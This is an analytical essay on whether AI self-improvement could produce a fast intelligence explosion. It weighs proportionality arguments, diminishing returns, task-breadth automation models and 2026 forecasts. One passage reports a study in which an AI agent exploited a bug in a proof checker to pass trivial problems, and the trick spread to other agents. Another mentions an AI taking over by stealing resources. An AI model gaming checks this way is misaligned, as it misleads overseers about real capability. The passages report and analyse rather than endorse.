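The argument for a fast takeoff requires what Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis", that whenever a system's intelligence rises, its skill at designing other intelligent systems rises in the same proportion. If every generation of AI can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the designers of the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to produce a superintelligence.

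How quickly those generations pass is a separate matter. Yudkowsky gives a deliberately naive example in which computer speed doubles every 18 months while humans do the research. If the researchers ran on the computers they were improving, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe these figures, but he does think research would go substantially faster if researchers could speed up their own thinking.

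Chalmers supports his thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He says a relatively small difference in design ability meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance.

Thorstad objects that this argument shifts from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they couldn't have designed a computer. Chalmers could avoid this by using "design ability" throughout, since his general argument doesn't need the word "intelligence". But then the example would work only if Turing's machines had design ability of their own, which isn't obvious, and if the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, which is doubtful. The example is also a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had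 not yet been made.

I think Thorstad is right about the example. It leaves the thesis as a plausible guess about AI research, with no evidence that the returns would last.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Thorstad expects diminishing returns mainly because researchers make the easy discoveries first, and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. He argues that AI systems doing research would have the same trouble, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

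His most relevant example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The research effort needed to maintain that pace rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom assumed that a similar rate of progress came from constant effort. Thorstad concludes instead that recalcitrance was rising, and that Bostrom's equation wouldn't even give exponential growth.

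Bostrom's assumption was wrong, but for chips the conclusion doesn't follow. The effort needed for each *doubling* rose eighteenfold, but recalcitrance is the effort needed for each *unit*. The transistor count doubled about 21 times over the period, so the last doubling added roughly a million times as many transistors as the first. Since that doubling took only eighteen times the effort, recalcitrance fell enormously.

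Research effort doubled only about four times, so the transistor count doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, and their effort had grown in step with the chips' capacity, progress would have accelerated despite the rising difficulty. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would also have prevented the steady exponential progress that human engineers achieved.

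Thorstad's other objection is stronger because he denies that effort would grow in step with capacity. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew linearly at best. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to transistor count, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks what sort of intelligence that could be.

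Research effort doesn't have to grow as fast as capacity, though. On the Moore's law figures, capacity would keep doubling at a steady rate if each doubling raised research effort by about 14%, and would double faster if effort rose by more. Twice as many chips can also run twice as many copies of the same AI, which doubles the workforce even if no copy becomes cleverer. But two teams rarely do twice as much research as one, partly because they have to divide the work and combine the results. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that this could limit progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

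### Does "explosive" depend on the unit?

Suppose a random draw would match an AI's best result once in 1,000 tries, and that its best result becomes twice as rare every year. After ten years, a random draw would match it about once in a million tries. The rarity has grown exponentially, but optimisation power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the rarity, so it has grown linearly, by one bit a year, from about 10 to about 20.

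Chess skill can also be measured on different scales. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the points. Computer chess ratings rose roughly linearly on this scale for decades. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), the computer scientist Ed Felten describes an equivalent system, "ExpElo", that makes the same predictions from the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference. Computer chess progress is exponential on the ExpElo scale.

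Felten prefers Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI. They also divide human players into 200-point classes. A commenter replied that we can only know which player is better, so the growth rate of any rating is arbitrary. Felten agreed that this was arguably true of chess, but not of tasks with a natural measure, such as the percentage of images a system mislabels.

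This weakens some of Thorstad's evidence. Linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the finding that exponential growth in computing power brings linear gains depends partly on measuring chess skill in Elo. The odds aren't necessarily a better measure, and Thorstad could fairly ask why they should track the ability to do research.

Measures of general AI progress have the same problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index with the "time horizons" measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, judged by how long the task takes people. Scores on the index have risen in roughly a straight line, while time horizons have risen sharply. If time horizons were proportional to capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6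 would be bigger than all the progress before it. The essay argues that the two graphs show essentially the same progress on different scales, and that neither scale measures capability in units of constant size.

Exponential growth doesn't have to be fast, either. Princeton CITP gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially but slowly. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold.

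But changing the unit can't change *when* anything happens. An AI system that first designs a working successor without human help in March does so in March on every scale. Growth that becomes infinite in finite time also does so when measured in bits. In the last column of the table above, the values 10 and 100 become gains of 3.3 and 6.6 bits, and the gain still becomes infinite at year 10. So an argument for the third case would still hold in Yudkowsky's unit, while an argument for merely exponential growth would become one for linear growth.

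The choice of unit also affects what you can put into Bostrom's equation. An AI that improved its design by blind guessing would need twice as many tries for each extra bit, so its recalcitrance, measured in bits, would double with each bit gained. If its effort grew only in proportion to its bits, progress would become very slow. A system with more insight would do better, but the definition doesn't determine by how much. "Optimisation power is proportional to intelligence" is therefore an empirical claim that has to be tested, and whether it is true can depend on the unit.

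### Measured returns to AI research

Economists can avoid part of this problem by measuring software efficiency, or how little computing power a program needs to reach a given level of performance. Efficiency has a natural unit, since a program that needs half the computing power is twice as efficient. If doubling total research effort eventually doubles efficiency, the return is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, the return is 2. If AI systems do all the research, and doubling their efficiency doubles how much research they do, a return above 1 makes progress accelerate and a return below 1 makes it slow down. A similar calculation gives a return of about 5 for chips under Moore's law.

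Nobody has a reliable estimate of the returns to R&D in AI software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates returns in several kinds of software, including computer chess, but reports that frequent measurements over time are rare. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive but highly uncertain evidence of increasing returns in AI. It attributes the uncertainty to weak data and poorly specified models, and recommends targeted experiments.

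Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software has improved, and that correcting this makes an intelligence explosion more likely. But some of the best ideas in AI help mainly when developers also train larger models, and if progress depends on such ideas, better software alone won't sustain it. Epoch AI considers the net effect unclear.

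*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a condition that covers more of the feedback loop. It multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They measure how much AI technology improves with more research effort, how much research effort increases with more capable AI, and how much more capable AI becomes as the technology improves. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. With invented values of 2, 0.4 and 1, the product is 0.8, so progress would slow down without outside help.

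On this model, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive. That requires more than making people 15% faster at their own tasks, because human work is only one input to research. A rough calculation from the past two years of progress puts the actual return below the threshold. This is evidence that an intelligence explosion is not already under way, but the return could rise as AI systems take over more of the work.

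Even if the return were well above 1, progress would eventually run into limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that after AI automates AI research, software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching them. At the recent pace of about a factor of ten a year, that would be 6 to 16 years of progress. The range reflects the researchers' assumptions more than measurement, but a small part of that progress would be enough for a fast takeoff if it came within months.

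All these calculations treat research effort as a single quantity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls that assumption implausible for AI research and separates two ways better AI could speed up the research. With the same computing power, an AI system could get more done on the research tasks it can already do, or it could become able to do a larger share of the tasks. The first is close to Yudkowsky's optimisation power divided by resources, while the second is a kind of breadth. AI companies report that their models already speed up their research, but there is no agreed way to measure how much of that research the models have automated.

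## Fast takeoff if capability is breadth across tasks

Bostrom's equation represents intelligence as one quantity that contributes to its own growth. Robin Hanson starts from breadth and reaches a different conclusion. In a review of *Superintelligence* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he defines intelligence as an ability to do mental tasks, "averaged over many tasks". Such an average is hard to raise by improving on only a few tasks. If a system scores the same on 1,000 tasks and you double its score on ten of them, its average rises by 1%.

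Hanson expects machines to eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, and thinks this could greatly speed up economic growth. But he doubts a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources starts with a machine that a person with ordinary tools can usually beat, and within weeks the machine is powerful enough to take over the world.

Hanson thinks of minds and software as collections of modules that each do one kind of job. Most tasks draw on many modules, so a system that does well at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good ones. To out-innovate the rest of the world across that range, a project would have to improve most of them, which he considers too much work for a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons. Everyone else is improving software too, and if better software helps people write still better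 software, it helps the project's rivals nearly as much. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it would give up the revenue it needs to grow.

On this view, the general factor in human test scores isn't evidence that an engineer could raise intelligence by improving one part of a mind. People's scores would correlate even if their mental modules varied independently, and Thomson made a point close to this in 1916. Hanson compares believers in a local explosion to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and who might picture a blacksmith forging one.

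### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson made a similar case in 2008, in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries.

The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team first publicly showed a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video calls. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concludes that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well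 as a few big ones.

Yudkowsky thought the difference was mostly how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. A computer mouse helps an engineer edit a document but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI could improve the part of itself that does the inventing.

Hanson later added to his evidence. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes fifteen reasons from one of Hanson's books, including that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in 60 years of research and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. A commenter objected that the studies Hanson cites support such claims less strongly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), Hanson points out that firms are already "superintelligences" of a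 kind and improve slowly. But firms are an imperfect precedent because they can't copy their best employees.

In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI would have to beat the rest of the world at only two things to take over: stealing resources and making itself smarter. Average performance across all mental tasks is therefore the wrong thing to watch, unless those two require most of the others. Hanson thinks innovation does require most of them. He says a project could be much better at learning only by being much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

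### The betterness explosion

In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), Hanson mocked the idea of a single source of improvement by imagining that someone discovered a general theory of what makes anything better. They could use it to improve their health, finances and work habits, then the theory itself, until they were improving everything around them at tremendous speed. Nobody expects this to happen, because making a body healthier and making a bridge stronger have almost nothing in common. Hanson thinks the word "intelligence" covers nearly as mixed a collection of things.

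One reader replied on Overcoming Bias that this was a straw man. The reader argued that no single mechanism could improve tea, cars and planets, but that there could well be mechanisms behind all intelligent behaviour, and that improving those would raise performance generally. Hanson answered that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much the same as a theory of betterness. He said such theories could exist but were unlikely to add great power.

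Another reader thought engineers could manage without a theory. Given a brain-like program, they could add some neurons, see whether it ran mazes better, and keep the changes that helped. Actual progress in AI has been closer to this. Training a single language model on more text made it better at translation, coding and answering questions together, though nobody had a comprehensive theory of intelligence. Hanson's claim that there is "no one place to improve it" now looks much weaker.

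It would be hard for an AI to recognise a better successor by work that nobody can easily mark, such as a research plan whose value won't be clear for years. A further reply was that an AI can't evaluate anything more intelligent than itself. That goes too far, since a weak chess player can see who won a game between stronger players.

Hanson's doubts about a *local* explosion have held up better. In 2008 he listed information leaks among the reasons competitors stay close, and thought such leaks largely explained why farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions. In October 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the top four places on Epoch AI's index, although the gaps between the companies' unreleased models may be larger.

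### Why steady automation can end abruptly

Steady gains in breadth can produce a sudden takeoff, although Hanson expects breadth to slow takeoff because improving thousands of things takes a long time. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work, and AI does some of that work instantly while people do the rest at their old speed.

| Share of the work that becomes instant | Hours left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
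| 20% | 80 | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

If AI makes a share f of the work instant, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Suppose AI takes over one more of the original 100 hours of work every month. The project reaches double speed after 50 months, but it goes from 10 times to 100 times its original speed in only nine, from month 90 to month 99. AI takes over work at the same rate in those nine months as in all the others.

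The last stage goes even faster if the project is itself AI research, because each speed-up also speeds up further automation. If the first hour still takes about a month to automate, and the pace of automation rises in proportion to the speed-up, automating the first ten hours takes 9.5 months and automating the last ten takes half a month. The whole process takes 50 months instead of 100.

These calculations assume that people can't skip the remaining tasks or do them faster, and that automated work takes no time, even to check. If checking each automated task takes 5% of the time the task used to take, the speed-up at 99% automation falls from 100 times to about 17, and it can never exceed 20. The calculations also assume that one person does the tasks in sequence, or that people whose work AI has taken over can help with what remains. If a laboratory automates its programmers' work and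 the programmers can't run its microscopes, the queue for the microscopes stays as long as before.

A list of tasks can also leave out abilities that a job requires. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but thinks it is "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because models lack basic abilities to learn. An employee who can pass a test of every task in a job may still do the job badly if they have to be told everything again each morning.

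Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to argue against an intelligence explosion. He draws on the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who argue that growth is limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve, however good people get at everything else. As machines make some goods very cheap, the economy spends a smaller share of its income on them and a larger share on things machines can't yet make. Further progress in making the cheap goods then adds less and less to growth.

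The 90% row in the table illustrates their point, since the project is only ten times as fast even though AI has taken over nearly all the work. If 5% of the work can never be automated, the speed-up can't exceed 20 times, even if AI is a million times better than people at the other 95%. The Specialist could lay out chips instantly and still save only the hours that people used to spend on layout. But by the same formula, the speed-up would rise abruptly if AI could do the last few tasks. Thorstad and those who expect a fast takeoff can therefore accept the same arithmetic, but they must disagree about whether some essential task will remain unautomated for a long time.

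Depth can get round a bottleneck by making a task unnecessary. A scientist with better judgement may need two experiments where a colleague needs ten. Suppose experiments take up half of a project and AI does everything else instantly, so the project runs 2 times as fast. If better judgement also cuts the number of experiments by four-fifths, the project runs 10 times as fast, even though AI still can't run any of them.

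### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a forecasting model around this idea in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He measured capability as breadth, using the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily do, with each task weighted by its economic value. He measured takeoff as the time it would take for that share to rise from 20% to 100%.

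The model's main quantity is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Training an AI that can do more of the tasks takes more effective compute. Davidson's central guess was that an AI that can do 100% of them would take about 10,000 times as much as one that can do 20%. Developers increase effective compute by spending more, buying better chips and finding better algorithms. As AI takes over more tasks, it does more of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster. The tasks that people still do limit this speed-up, as in the table.

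Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better hardware multiplies effective compute by 1.5, larger investments by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, for a combined factor of about 11, which they round down to 10. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes four years. If automation raised the rate to 100-fold a year after the first two years, the remaining 100-fold increase would take one year, for a total of three.

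Davidson's own median in 2023 was also about three years. That estimate is now mostly of historical interest, because it came before anyone could measure how much AI was speeding up AI research. Newer models use milestones in particular jobs instead of the share of all cognitive tasks AI can do. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

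They used to predict this from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up and assume the remainder keeps doubling, so an engineer who works 1.5 times as fast today would later work 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast. The speed-up is closer to what they want to forecast, but this method depends on knowing its present value, which engineers may overestimate.

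### Automating AI research alone

AI research is a tiny part of the world's cognitive work, so a system that could do all of it and nothing else would still fall far short of 20% of cognitive tasks by value. Takeoff as Davidson measures it would not have started, even though AI could already be improving AI at full speed.

Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of this research. In the example where AI research speeds up its own automation, the halfway mark comes after 37.5 of the 50 months, when three-quarters of the time has gone. Half is therefore a later threshold than it sounds, even though by the simple sum it only doubles the speed of research.

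The research organisation Forethought examined this trigger in 2025. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson asked what would follow if AI could do every task in AI research while the number of chips stayed the same, so that progress had to come from software alone. They thought an explosion was plausible because past research seemed to have improved software quickly enough for the loop to sustain itself. The main doubt was whether a fixed stock of chips could run enough experiments. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten.

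Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines capability more broadly, as the ability to substitute for human researchers in general, and argues that AI with this ability would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. A tenfold speed-up requires 90% of the work to become instant if the rest takes as long as before. In biology, that 90% would have to include much of the time researchers spend waiting for cells to grow, unless better judgement made most of those experiments unnecessary. Research on AI software has fewer such delays, so it could take off first.

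### Pathways and frictions in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues define both AGI and superintelligence by breadth across human tasks. They describe four pathways from one to the other, which could run in parallel:

- **Scaling:** developers use more computing power, bigger models and more data.
- **New methods:** researchers replace or substantially change the way they build AI today.
- **Groups of agents:** many AGIs divide up work as people do in companies and markets.
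- **Recursive improvement:** AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

The two main definitions give very different results for groups of agents. If a company runs a million copies of an AGI and organises them well, the group might outperform any organisation of human experts, although no copy has become cleverer. The group would be a superintelligence by the definition in Genewein and colleagues' paper. Genewein and colleagues leave open how many kinds of problem a group could solve this way, and whether copies of one model are varied enough to gain much from working together.

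They also distinguish three kinds of recursive improvement. First, AI systems can design better code and chips, which is the only kind that resembles Good's machine that designs a better machine. Second, AI systems can produce proofs, tools and other data that later systems learn from, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games. Third, AI systems can specialise, which frees resources for more systems and further specialisation.

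Seven frictions could slow all this down.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new material for training | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient methods |
| Neural networks | Today's methods may not be able to reach AGI | New methods, which weaker AI could help to find |
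| Harder research | Researchers have already made the easy discoveries | More AI researchers and better-chosen experiments |
| Abstraction | AI that learned human concepts may not form new ones | Large groups of AIs, or learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can mark superhuman work quickly and reliably | AI that helps to write and mark tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or a public backlash lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

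Genewein and colleagues return to the eighteenfold rise in the effort behind Moore's law when they discuss research getting harder. Training more human researchers takes years, but a company could run about twenty times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computers away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the company could run eighteen times as many at the same cost after about 15 months. This answers the shortage of researchers well, but the extra researchers would still have to share computers for their experiments.

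To illustrate the abstraction friction, they imagine training a modern model on as much text as it gets now, but with only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to work out general relativity. A system that has to test new concepts against the physical world can improve only as fast as its experiments allow, so it couldn't make all of AI research instant.

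The evaluation problem has already appeared on a small scale. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread to other agents. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. In a loop of AI improving AI, an error like this could make progress look fast on every test while the systems got no better at research.

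### Forecasts from November 2026

In November 2026 METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

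The estimate changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a research group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Making each researcher 1.7 times as productive would not be enough to produce that speed-up. If progress grew with the square root of researchers' productivity, AI would have to make them about 2.9 times as productive.

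Lifland and colleagues forecast two milestones. The first, Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. This requires breadth across AI research, because no human would be there to do the tasks the AI couldn't. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This requires both depth and breadth, and such an AI could automate all white-collar work.

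Their simple extrapolations have the AI researcher arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and most of these leave out further speed-up from automation. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure, and a later date if the runs must also match a slower pace in May. Davidson's newer, simpler model predicts superintelligence in about a year if software alone can sustain an explosion.

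The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of these methods rely on the same few months of data from one company. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Three months earlier, a speed-up of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance in even the group's most aggressive forecast, and its members haven't worked out what their model got wrong. METR also measured something different from what the group forecast. Faster gains on well-specified tests don't show that AI can do the parts of research that are hard to specify, which may be the last to be automated.

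*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues this point using records of how OpenAI's staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could finish with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizons predicted. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) accepts that the evidence points to earlier dates but argues that some forecasters are overreacting.

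Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, also expects a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project. The table shows which kind of capability each forecast is about.

| What has to arrive | Kind of capability | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | All the tasks in AI research | Lifland and colleagues: likely in 2027; *Quickly, There’s No Time*: somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
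| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Expert depth at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues: 35–65% before 2028 |
| An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Depth beyond every expert | Erdil: about 20% before 2029; Kokotajlo: over 50% |
| Full automation | Breadth across all work | Erdil: median of 2040 |

Lifland and colleagues' forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

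Comparing Erdil's 2040 with Lifland and colleagues' 2027 would greatly exaggerate their disagreement, because the two dates refer to different things. Erdil and Kokotajlo differ by about 30 percentage points or more on the explosion itself, and Patel reports that neither considers this a huge difference. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If full automation includes physical work, AI could outperform every human expert at research years before robots took over the last jobs in kitchens and on building sites.
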